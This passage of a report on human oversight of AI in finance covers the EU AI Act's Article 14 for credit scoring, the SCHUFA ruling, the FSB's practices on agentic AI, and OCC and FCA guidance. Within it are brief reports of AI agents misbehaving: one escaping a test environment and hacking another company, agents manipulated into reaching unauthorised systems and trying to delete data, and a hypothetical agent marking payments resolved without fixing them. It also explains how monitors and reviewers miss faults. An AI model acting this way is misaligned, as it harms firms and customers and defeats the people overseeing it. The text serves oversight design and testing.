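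Before the trial begins, the lender should write down what it will measure, as the Joint Research Centre did when it registered its hypotheses in advance. The main measures are the number of errors that officers corrected and the number of correct decisions that they changed to wrong ones, counted separately for approvals and refusals. The log should also record the time spent on each case and whether the officer opened the explanation. A questionnaire can help explain the results but cannot replace them.

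A lender can then continue the test in daily work. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a credit-scoring company to add a slider that let lenders adjust the machine's score, and gave it to a randomly chosen half of them. A bank could similarly introduce a new review screen one office at a time, in random order. If the bank stores the system's original score with each officer's adjustment, it can use repayment records a year later to check which adjustments were justified.

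## The EU AI Act and credit scoring: human oversight that must be designed and documented

From 2 December 2027, new AI systems that score individuals for credit in the EU must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes this duty and expressly mentions "human-machine interface tools". The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system and sells it or uses it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A bank that buys a scoring system is a deployer, while one that builds its own is both.

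### Which financial systems are high-risk

Article 14 of the Act applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and two of them concern the core business of lenders and insurers.

| Use | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Assessing an individual's creditworthiness or setting a credit score | Yes |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for an individual's life or health insurance | Yes |
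| Assessing a company's creditworthiness | No |
| Detecting financial fraud | No |
| Pricing car or home insurance | No |
| Managing insurance claims or designing products | No, if the system does nothing else |
| Trading securities or releasing payments | No |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it would apply the list of high-risk uses. According to a summary on Mondaq, a system that scores individuals remains high-risk whatever other functions it has. The law firm William Fry notes that the exclusion for fraud detection applies to credit but not to insurance. An insurance pricing system that also helps to detect fraud therefore stays high-risk, unless the fraud function is really a separate system with its own purpose.

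Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) mentions an exception for systems that are unlikely to do serious harm, such as those with no material effect on the decision. A lender will rarely qualify for it by having an officer sign every decision, because the exception excludes systems that profile people, and a credit score is almost by definition a profile.

A payment agent falls outside the list, so Article 14 can serve only as a model for overseeing it.

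### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online text that includes the 2026 amendments, begins with a general requirement that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For a lender, those risks are chiefly discrimination and wrongful refusals, so a trial that counts only the bad loans that officers stop would miss most of what the article is meant to address.

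The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. Article 14 lists five things that the overseer must be enabled to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The EDPS paper of September 2025 describes assumptions about oversight that often fail in practice, several of which correspond to items on this list. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so it is evidence only about how oversight works.

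The overseer must understand the system's capabilities and limits and be able to detect anomalies and malfunctions. A credit officer who sees only referred applications cannot detect problems in those the system declines on its own, so someone needs to see those too. The EDPS recommends showing operators examples of the system's failures during training, because research has found that direct exposure to them can reduce automation bias.

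The Act's wording that officers should be able to "remain aware" of automation bias is weak, because a line of text on the screen could make them aware of it without changing any of their decisions. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, for example, the warning did not make professionals follow the biased system less often than the fair one.

An explanation may not be enough for a reviewer to interpret the output correctly. EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of a machine-learning system. They chose significantly less accurately when the system's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation. A trial of an explanation screen should therefore include wrong scores with plausible reasons.

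The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", which is more than a right to send the occasional case to a supervisor. An override button is also no use if officers are penalised for missing targets when they use it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Many processed the notices without a proper review, partly because they had volume targets. A credit officer who must close 80 files a day may be in much the same position.

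Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The article does not define a safe state for a lender. Holding applications for manual review would probably qualify, but declining every applicant during the stop would harm the people the article protects. Unlike the EU's trading rules, Article 14 does not specify how quickly the system must stop.

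The Act also requires two people to confirm a result separately, but only for certain biometric identification systems. A lender that still wants a second reviewer can have both reviewers decide without seeing each other's answers, which the EDPS notes can reduce the influence of the first judgement.

### When the duties apply

High-risk systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect less than a week before that date and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring and insurance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

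Many scoring systems will remain exempt for longer. If a system is on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, the Act will apply only once its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a vendor that has supplied one lender before the deadline can keep supplying identical systems to others. A bank could run an unchanged system for years without having to comply with Article 14.

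The Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which includes unplanned changes that affect compliance with requirements such as Article 14. Replacing a poor review screen with a better one might therefore bring an exempt system under the Act, so a cautious legal department might prefer to keep the old screen.

### The provider's file and the deployer's duties

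| Document or duty | Who is responsible | What it covers on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management and testing (Article 9) | Provider | Tests before launch, against measures and thresholds set in advance |
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Provider | A description of the user interface, an assessment of the oversight measures, and signed and dated test reports |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | The oversight measures and the means of interpreting the output |
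| Assignment of overseers (Article 26) | Deployer | People with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Deployer | How the firm will carry out the oversight measures |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Both | Records that the system generates automatically |

The technical documentation must demonstrate that the system complies. Providers of credit-scoring and insurance systems assess their own compliance, so nobody outside the firm has to check it before launch. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale.

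The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Besides assigning overseers, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, tell applicants that it uses the system and keep the logs, usually for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

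Since the 2026 amendment, the Act's general rule on staff knowledge requires firms to take measures to support their staff's *AI literacy*, but not to guarantee any individual's level. Article 26 is stricter, as it still requires firms to assign competent people to oversight.

A bank can also become a provider by adapting a general-purpose AI tool to score borrowers. The amended Act then requires the original supplier to disclose known limitations and failure modes and to give the bank technical access for testing, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk use. The disclosed failure modes would be a good source of seeded cases.

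### How the duties fit banking rules

The Act lets financial firms reuse some existing arrangements. A bank that complies with the governance rules in EU financial law automatically fulfils the duty to monitor the system's operation, and it can keep the logs with its other regulatory records. But complying with those rules does not automatically fulfil the duty to assign competent people to oversee the system.

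The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for EU banks, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law. Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU’s AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes* reports that the EBA rated only the consumer's right to an explanation, which also appears in the Consumer Credit Directive, as "fully aligned". The EBA rated most of the others "partially aligned" or "complementary" and left about a third unrated because financial law had no comparable provision.

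Because there is no conflict, a bank can place the new work within its existing structure of business line, risk function and internal audit, but it still has to do that work. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the EBA was meeting national authorities to make sure that bankers adequately oversee processes handled by AI. National financial supervisors will generally enforce the Act's high-risk rules at the firms they already supervise, so the same officials may look at both sets of records.

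### The missing standards

A provider would normally use *harmonised standards* to judge how much evidence is enough. The European standards organisations write these technical specifications at the Commission's request, and authorities presume that a provider that follows them complies with the law. The standards for high-risk AI are late, and the EU gave this as one of its main reasons for the postponement.

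The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Article 14 and the deployer's duties. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guide to human oversight under the Act. It can help a firm organise its work, but a national guide does not create the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard does. For now, each provider has to decide how to show that people can oversee its system.

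### The SCHUFA judgment: when a person's involvement is real

Lenders already face related limits under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant still has the right to have a person intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

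The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that sells scores to lenders. A rejected loan applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely supplied information while the lender made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that treating only the lender's step as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because applicants would have to ask the lender to explain the score, and the lender generally would not have an explanation.

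A lender therefore cannot rely on an employee having handled the file after the score arrived. The outcome must not depend too heavily on the score, although the Court set no percentage and did not say what the employee must do. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a token gesture is not enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The EDPS goes further and recommends that firms treat a system as autonomous when its operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

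When a lender declines applicants below a lower cut-off and refers the middle group to an officer, the automatic refusals are solely automated and need one of the exceptions. The referred cases are harder to classify. If officers confirm 98 of every 100 refusals the system recommends, that rate does not show whether they read the files. The lender can find out with seeded cases, such as 20 files in which a payslip contradicts the income the system used. Officers who catch 17 of them are evidently reading the files, but if they catch only two, the system is making the decisions. No court has to accept such a trial as proof, but it is much better evidence than a written procedure stating that officers review each case.

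These reviews are likely to become more common because EU countries have had to apply the new Consumer Credit Directive since 20 November 2026. It entitles consumers to request human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. A lender should also test the staff who handle these requests, because they may have a strong motive to confirm their colleagues' decisions.

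### Does the Act require a trial?

Article 14 clearly requires that human oversight be possible, but it is debatable whether it also requires evidence from trials that the oversight works. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how effective oversight is.

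A lawyer could argue that the Act requires only a checklist, so a provider complies if the screen displays the score and its reasons, the override and stop controls work, and the manual explains them. The provider must design the system so that people "can" oversee it and are "enabled" to do five things, which describes the system's properties rather than its users' performance. The provider also cannot control how many files a bank gives its officers or whether managers discourage overrides, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. Nothing in the Act sets a number of participants, a detection rate or a time limit. The EU can write specific tests when it wants them, as it did when it required trading firms to test their systems with twice their usual peak of messages.

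The argument for trials rests on the word "effectively" and on two other articles. Article 9 requires testing to ensure that the system meets all the requirements in its section of the Act, including Article 14. The provider must set the measures and thresholds before testing and finish testing before launch. Article 11 requires documentation that demonstrates compliance. A provider can check that a screen has an override button by inspecting it, but it can hardly demonstrate that people can detect anomalies or interpret a score correctly without watching some people try. This matters in practice, because participants in the experiments on loan reviewers had clear screens and were completely free to disagree with the system, yet still made poor use of its advice.

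The case for trials seems stronger for the provider, at least for the duties that depend on perception and understanding. Articles 9 and 11 would mean little for human oversight if a provider could satisfy them without any evidence from users. But this reading does not obviously require a large experiment. A provider might meet it by having 15 credit officers review applications with known faults. The reading also does not require the provider to prove that officers and the system together decide better than the system alone, a standard that most of the reviewers in those experiments would have failed.

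The argument is weaker for the deployer because Article 26 requires competent overseers with authority and support but does not mention testing them. A supervisor might accept training certificates and job descriptions as evidence of compliance. Authorities and courts have not settled either point, since the duties do not yet apply. A harmonised standard could settle much of this by specifying trials or accepting a checklist.

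Until then, a bank can reasonably ask its vendor for trial results and check whether they apply to its office. Suppose the vendor's officers caught 42 of 50 seeded errors while reviewing 40 files a day. A bank whose officers review 120 files a day cannot rely on that figure and should repeat the trial at its own pace. If the bank's officers catch only 20, the vendor's screen may still comply with Article 14, but the bank would struggle to argue that it gives its overseers the support Article 26 requires.

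## What financial supervisors said in 2026 about overseeing AI agents

The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight does not cover an agent that only releases payments, and neither does RTS 6, which applies only to trading. In 2026, supervisors addressed such agents mainly through guidance that firms may adapt or ignore. The most detailed advice on operators came from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities across countries. In June it proposed that firms assess whether the people overseeing their AI do so effectively. Neither the FSB nor the American bank supervisor that published its own framework in November requires firms to run trials with operators.

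### The American guidance of April 2026

US banking regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026. They left out generative and agentic AI because they considered it "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the FSB by Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation.

The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that estimates a borrower's risk of default but not a payment agent built on a language model, even though the agent can act on the mistakes it makes. Better Markets complained that existing frameworks provide the least coverage for the most consequential forms of AI.

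The regulators had a reasonable case for the exclusion, because the usual methods of model validation suit agents poorly. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said that their traditional approach to validation could not continue unchanged as agents spread, because studying how a model turns inputs into outputs does not work well for very complex models. They wanted more testing and monitoring of what the whole system does. The exclusion also has limited effect on operators, because model validation does not test them anyway.

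### What the FSB means by effective oversight

The FSB published a draft of 12 "sound practices" on 10 June 2026, the tenth of which is about human oversight. In the draft, the FSB calls oversight meaningful if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The Polish employment advisers, for example, lacked usable authority, and the Australian welfare staff with volume targets lacked the incentive.

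The draft recommends that firms design a system so that staff can judge its outputs and know its limits. It also recommends that they record when people override the system and use any patterns they find to improve both the system and its oversight. To counter automation bias, the FSB suggests performance measures that reward good oversight decisions. However, paying reviewers only for the errors they find would encourage needless rejections.

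After launch, staff who did not help design the system should monitor it. They are more objective than its designers but know less about how it can fail, so the firm has to train them. A firm that buys a system should check how far the vendor designed it for human oversight and who will oversee it when the vendor installs a new version.

The FSB describes six common forms of oversight. The last column of this table adds a measure that would suit a trial of each.

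| Form | How it works | What a trial could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision | Wrong items stopped and correct items rejected |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person intervenes periodically or when necessary | Time to intervene, including when no alert appears |
| AI-in-the-loop | An AI system helps with monitoring and alerts people | Faults the AI misses and real alerts that people dismiss |
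| Human-in-command | Managers decide how much autonomy the system has | Whether they reduce it when they see evidence of a fault |
| Kill switch | A person halts the system or reduces its autonomy in stages | Time to a confirmed stop and the state of unfinished work |
| Contestability | A customer can appeal to a person | Share of wrong decisions that the appeal corrects |

The draft adds controls on how agents handle money. A firm might require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value, or keep the agent out of the payment system so that a person has to execute each payment. The firm should also define what the agent may never do.

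The FSB wants firms to monitor an agent's intermediate steps as well as its results. An agent that starts to query databases it does not need for its task may be exceeding its role. An operator can react before any wrong payment appears, but only if the screen shows these queries. If they appear only in a technical log, the operator may miss them, just as Knight's staff left 97 emails unread.

### Reading approval patterns

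The draft says firms should investigate overseers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them, which the FSB calls rubber-stamping. It says firms should also investigate overseers whose overrides suggest that the agent is badly misaligned with what the firm wants. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* recommends a similar review of approvals, changes, escalations and overrides. These reviews take little extra work because firms already have the logs.

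Using approval records to spot careless reviewers is also slow when the agent is good. Suppose a reviewer checks 500 payments a day from an agent that gets 99.9% of them right. On average, one payment is wrong every two days. There is a 5% chance that all 3,000 payments over six days are correct, so the firm needs about six days before a perfect approval record becomes suspicious. If the agent is right 99.99% of the time, the firm needs about 60 days. It must also know the agent's true error rate, which it can learn only by having somebody else check a sample thoroughly.

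By putting 20 seeded cases in the queue, the firm could have an answer within a week. The draft's advice on human oversight does not mention seeded cases. Approval patterns are still useful for deciding whom to test first, such as a reviewer who approves 40 payments in a minute.

### Triggers for changing the form of oversight

The FSB's draft recommends that firms define triggers for moving an agent from one form of oversight to another, based on performance measures or user requests. For example, an agent might normally send payments by itself while a person monitors it, but lose permission to do so when its error rate rises.

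For example, a bank could check a random sample of 1,000 payments each week and require human approval of all payments if it finds four or more errors. If the agent is 99.9% accurate, the sample will contain one error on average, and chance alone will set off the trigger in about one week in 50. If the error rate rises to 0.5%, the trigger will go off in roughly three weeks out of four. This is a reasonable balance between false alarms and missed problems when accuracy declines gradually, but a sudden fault could run for days before the next sample. The bank would need faster signals to catch it, such as a jump in payments that other banks return.

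The bank must also have enough people to carry out the new form of oversight. If the agent makes 10,000 payments a day and a proper check takes one minute, the bank needs about 21 reviewers working eight-hour shifts to approve them all. Three reviewers could approve at most 1,440 on the first day, leaving more than 8,500 waiting. Managers would then be under pressure to let the reviewers hurry, just when the bank has evidence that the agent is making mistakes.

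A firm can find this out beforehand by setting off the trigger in an exercise and letting the queue build up for a few hours. It might conclude that approving every payment is impossible and that the trigger should instead reduce the number of payments the agent may handle.

### What changed in the final version

The FSB (2026) listed about 120 responses to the consultation, many of them from banks, trade associations and technology companies. It issued the final report on 15 October.

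*Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reports that the FSB's main changes were to call for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. The draft had already suggested that firms list actions requiring approval, so this is a change of emphasis more than a new idea. The FSB attributed the stronger advice to the responses it received, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks agents bring. Policymakers had also become more worried after several incidents, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

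A trial should cover approval triggers that rely on the agent's own judgement of risk, because a single misunderstanding can affect both the action and the decision to ask for approval. An agent that misreads a payment of €900,000 as €900 would have no reason to ask. It is safer for a separate program to trigger approval based on the amount in the payment instruction. Testers can check this program by sending it a payment the agent has misread.

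The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms adapt their personnel procedures to treat agents as "synthetic employees". JPMorgan Chase and the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large firms in the capital markets, had objected to the phrase. Both wanted firms to focus on who is accountable for an agent and whether its actions can be traced. In the final version, the FSB instead advises firms to recognise that agents do not reason as people do and may interpret a goal unexpectedly.

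This matters for training reviewers and choosing test faults. A reviewer who thinks of the agent as a junior colleague will look for the mistakes a junior colleague makes. But an agent meant to reduce the number of unresolved payments might mark them as resolved without repairing them, and its dashboard would show excellent results. At least some of the faults in a trial should be mistakes no sensible employee would make.

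DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports further revisions on documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. It also describes a case study from the final report, in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Recordings of such attempts would also be useful for testing operators. A firm could replay the attempted deletion on the monitoring screen and see whether the person on duty notices.

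Human oversight remains the tenth practice in the final list, and the practices remain voluntary. Neither news report mentions a change to the advice on assessing overseers. Better Markets had asked the FSB to present the practices as a minimum and to encourage national authorities to turn them into firmer expectations. It feared that firms with a commercial reason to move fast would choose only the practices they already followed.

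### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published a framework for its examiners. The OCC considers the framework most applicable to generative and agentic AI, so it fills the gap that the April guidance left. Following an executive order from the autumn, the framework uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) for what earlier documents called artificial intelligence, though the term does not imply that the systems outperform people. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

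*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, stresses that the framework creates neither supervisory expectations nor enforceable standards. Nearly every sentence about banks in the framework contains "may" or "could". Examiners may use it to decide what to look at, and they can ask whether a bank has tested its operators, but a bank that has not done so is not in breach of the framework.

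The OCC bases the intensity of supervision on what could go wrong. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. A bank therefore cannot expect lighter supervision of a payment system just because its technology is old or simple.

Of the framework's sixteen components, the one on human controls is the most relevant to operators. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a person on the loop needs both the authority and the "practical ability to intervene". An organisation chart can show an operator's authority, but practical ability is harder to document. A timed drill on the operator's own screen would be much better evidence of it than a job description.

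The OCC suggests that banks set the degree of human involvement according to factors such as a use's potential consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume. These factors can conflict. A payment is hard to reverse, which favours human approval beforehand, but a bank that makes thousands of payments an hour cannot have a person study each one. The bank has to resolve this conflict itself and be ready to explain its choice.

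A bank may document, before launch and again after a material change, what an agent is for, which data and systems it can use and what actions it can take. The record may also include the circumstances that call for human review or suspension. This could be the most useful part for an operator, because it is a written rule on when to stop the agent. Knight's technicians had no such rule for their router. An operator can use the rule in an emergency only if it refers to things the operator can see. For example, a firm can test "suspend the agent if more than 20 payments come back within ten minutes" in a drill, but "suspend the agent if its behaviour is abnormal" is not much help.

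The framework's last group of components concerns assurance, which is evidence that controls continue to work. It covers testing, documentation, outside suppliers and internal audit, and how rigorous and independent the testing is may depend on the importance of the use. Because the OCC counts human review among the controls, a bank could reasonably include its operators' results in this evidence. The OCC wants monitoring to address both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A reviewer who has never faced a rare event can still have excellent average results, so the bank has to simulate such events.

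### The FCA's examples and the definition of an AI system

British supervisors rely more on examples. The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement, in October and updated it on 1 December. The examples come from the FCA's supervision, its contacts with industry and two programmes of its AI Lab: the Supercharged Sandbox, for experiments, and AI Live Testing, for systems closer to real use. Most participants in the Bank of England's roundtables thought that these two programmes already gave firms enough opportunity to test. Most also saw no need yet for detailed rules specific to AI.

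QA Financial's *BoE moves to test AI risks* quotes the FCA's broad definition of an AI system, which includes the model, the context in which the firm uses it, input and output controls, and "governance and human in the loop considerations". The definitions in the Bank of England's 2021 working paper were narrower and left out the person using the system. Under the FCA's definition, a firm that tests only its model has tested only part of its AI system. However, the definition does not specify how thoroughly the firm must examine the human part, or whether a written description of the approval process would be enough.

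The European Banking Authority's concern about oversight extends to repetitive tasks in banks' middle and back offices, Insurance Journal reported in May. Banks often give agents these tasks first, and reviewers are most likely to get bored checking them.

### The case against approving everything

Supervisors and firms disagree about how much human approval can achieve once agents do most of the work. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives of the Bank of England and the FSB considered overall human accountability more important than human approval. Firms at the Bank's roundtables also said that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop.

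The best argument against requiring a person to approve every step is the number of steps. An agent can complete a task with dozens of steps in seconds, and several agents may pass work to one another. A person who had to approve each step would either delay the work or stop reading. JPMorgan Chase says human approval is an important safeguard for irreversible or high-impact actions but has practical limits where many agents work together. It recommends adding automatic controls that check each action before it takes effect.

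GFMA argues that supervisors should judge oversight by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step formally exists. For low-risk uses, it prefers automatic alerts, comparisons with other models and independent testing to manual reviews that add no value. The experiments on loan reviewers give some support to this argument, since people in three of them made worse decisions than the system would have made alone. By the same standard, a firm that replaces a reviewer with an automatic alert should be able to show that the alert finds more errors than the reviewer did and that somebody responds to it.

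### The case for stronger human checks

Better Markets, by contrast, wants approval before an agent acts, because agents can spread harm faster than people can notice and repair it. It wants two approvals for some transactions, especially those involving customers' money. For agents that handle customers' money or make legally important decisions about consumers, it proposes a strong presumption against full autonomy, so the firm would have to justify letting the agent act alone.

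The two sides are partly talking about different arrangements. Speed is mainly a problem when a person monitors an agent that is already acting, because time may run out before that person understands the fault. The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported that the FSB's draft raised the same concern, that agents might depart from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly. When a person must approve actions beforehand, the problem is instead the volume of actions to review.

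Approval is therefore most useful for a small number of consequential actions. JPMorgan Chase, Better Markets and the FSB's final advice largely agree on this. JPMorgan Chase and GFMA want each firm to choose those actions based on its own risk assessment. Better Markets replies that a firm has less reason to prevent harm to others, such as when an agent wrongly refuses a customer a loan. It also wants the minimum level of oversight to depend on how risky the use is, not on the size of the firm.

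In a joint response, two associations of banks in the United States, BPI and IIB, also warned against requirements that would put financial institutions at a disadvantage compared with nonbank firms. This is a real risk if customers move to lenders with weaker controls. But Better Markets also worries about nonbanks, which it believes are deploying agents fastest and with the least supervision. It cites a lending platform that originates over 90% of its loans without human intervention and whose independent monitor found significant differences in approval rates. If nonbanks are the problem, supervisors could extend the checks to them instead of relaxing the checks for banks.

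Making a manager accountable for an AI agent does not fully replace approval of the agent's individual actions. A named manager who must answer for the agent's mistakes has good reason to pay for testing and set sensible limits, but cannot stop a particular payment without seeing it. Better Markets wants such a manager for every high-risk use, as well as strong checks. This seems right, because accountability takes effect over months and firms also need checks that can catch a mistake on the day it happens.

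### Limits and AI monitors

Automatic limits work at any speed, which makes them the most convincing alternative to human approval, but they need careful design. Suppose an agent may send payments of up to €10,000 without approval. If a fault sends 500 payments of €9,000 to the wrong accounts, each is below the limit, but the total is €4.5 million. The firm needs a second limit on the running total, much as ESMA expects trading firms to limit the sum of an algorithm's child orders. Even then, someone has to decide what to do when the agent reaches the limit, and a busy operator may just raise it.

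Outcome testing, in which the firm checks a sample of finished work, can find faults that no limit would catch. It is more useful for mistakes the firm can reverse, such as a wrong entry in an internal record, than for a payment that has already left the bank.

Another option is to let AI do much of the monitoring. In its June draft, the FSB expected this to become worthwhile as firms increase their use of AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* noted that some securities regulators were already experimenting with it. They call the technique "AI as a judge". Such a monitor can read every step an agent takes, which no person could do.

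The person's job then changes to reviewing alerts, which also needs testing. An agent might make 10,000 payments a day, ten of them wrong. If the AI monitor catches nine of the errors but also flags 1% of the correct payments, the operator receives about 109 alerts, of which only nine are real. With eleven false alarms for every real one, the operator might begin to dismiss the real ones too, so the firm should add known errors to the alert queue, as it would to an approval queue.

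As with Citibank's three approvers, a second opinion adds little if the reviewers all make the same mistake. An agent and its monitor may misread a file in the same way if they run on the same underlying model. Similarly, according to the FSB's draft, comparing a model with another system helps most when the other system uses different data or methods. A firm can measure how often the agent and the monitor make the same mistakes by giving both the same seeded cases, as it would with two human reviewers.

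None of the submissions supports its position with measurements of how well human approvers, limits or AI monitors catch an agent's errors. A firm could compare the three on its own work. For many payment agents, it would probably end up combining automatic limits for most payments, human approval for the few largest or most unusual, and an AI monitor to help find the unusual ones.

### Keeping the work going when an agent is suspended

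Stopping an agent is easier if the firm can manage without it. The OCC suggests that banks document and test how they would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the agent, continue the work and recover, at least for the more consequential or autonomous uses. The documentation and testing may cover fallback processes and outside agents that reach the bank through its customer channels. A bank cannot switch off a customer's agent, so its operators need a way to block the agent without locking out the customer.

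JPMorgan Chase gives the most detailed description of how an agent should stop safely. It recommends that, where appropriate, an agent that cannot finish safely should be able to pause, return to a known safe state, hand the task to a person or another process, or end its activity without losing data. The agent should also recognise when a service it depends on has failed, and avoid repeating an action over and over. The bank makes these recommendations for firms in general, and is still building the framework that will support its own more advanced agents.

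Handing over a half-finished task is harder than handing over a whole one. If an agent has changed a supplier's bank details and paid two of five invoices, an operator who doesn't know all of this may pay the same two invoices again, or pay the other three to an account nobody has checked. A trial should therefore stop the agent mid-task and ask the operator to finish the task correctly, using only what the screen displays.

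The draft's kill switch includes a gradual reduction in autonomy, moving a system in stages from acting by itself to human operation. This way, operators don't have to choose between letting a suspect agent continue and stopping all payments. But they must pick the right stage, and a small first reduction might leave a dangerous fault running. In drills, a bank can compare this design with an immediate full stop by measuring how much money leaves the bank under each.

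If an agent is unavailable, a bank can do only as much work by hand as its staff numbers allow. Suppose that a bank repairs 1,000 payments a day and that, as in Microsoft's account of BNY, an agent cuts each check from five or six minutes to 30 seconds. The work then takes about eight hours of staff time a day with the agent and about 92 without it. If the bank has reduced the team to match, the remaining staff can do less than a tenth of the work by hand. They may also have lost practice, and DIGIT lists deskilling among the risks that the FSB identified.

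Switching to another supplier's agent may not be quick either. GFMA told the FSB that firms have limited ability to replace one AI system with another and that advice on exit strategies should reflect this. It also asked for a case study on retiring an AI system responsibly, because the industry's practices are still developing. A replacement agent would make different mistakes from the old one, and operators would have to learn to recognise them during an emergency.

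The FSB's draft recommends scenario tests to check whether a firm's critical operations stay within an agreed tolerance for disruption. It describes a British library of such scenarios. In one scenario from the 2026 edition, an attacker uses AI agents to create false staff accounts and then commits fraud. This scenario would be a demanding test of a stop procedure. If the procedure depends on a manager's approval through the bank's own system, the operators cannot be sure that the approval, or an order to restart the agent, comes from a real manager. They would need another way to confirm who sent it, such as calling a phone number they already have.

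Only one of these submissions asks directly for proof that an agent can be switched off. Stephen T, who responded to the FSB as an individual, proposed that the final text include "tested deactivation" for material or high-risk agents. He pointed out that the FSB had said overriding an agent's actions or repairing their effects is sometimes difficult or impossible. He wanted to turn a general aspiration into a control that an examiner can check. A bank could comply by keeping a short record of each test, stating who stopped the agent, how long it took, which tasks were unfinished, and how many payments staff then completed by hand before the end of the day.

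## Nuclear control rooms: validating an interface with its real operators

A company that wants approval for a new nuclear control room in the United States must show that people can run the plant from it. It usually builds a full simulator of the room, brings in trained crews, simulates accidents without warning and measures what the crews do. Engineers call this *integrated system validation* because it tests equipment, software, procedures and people together. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out the method for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

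NRC staff use the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) to judge such trials. NRC regulations require control rooms to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles", but the guide itself is not law, and applicants can propose other methods. The 2012 text, the third revision, is still current. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) still relies on it, but warns that the NRC wrote it for large water-cooled reactors and that it could be too demanding for smaller, safer designs. Reviewers of those designs can concentrate on the human actions that matter most for safety.

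### From tasks to scenarios

Designers first decide which jobs to give to people. The NRC suggests automating an action that must follow within seconds of a pump failure, because operators are unlikely to recognise the failure and respond that quickly. Designers give people the jobs that need judgement, along with some that a machine could do if operators would otherwise get bored or lose track of the plant.

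In the *task analysis*, the designers describe each human task and list what it requires: alarms, information, decisions, controls, help from colleagues and time. The analysis has to cover detecting failed automation and switching to a backup. For a bank's payment agent, one task would be stopping the agent halfway through a batch. The operator would need to know which payments had gone out, which were waiting and when the next batch was due.

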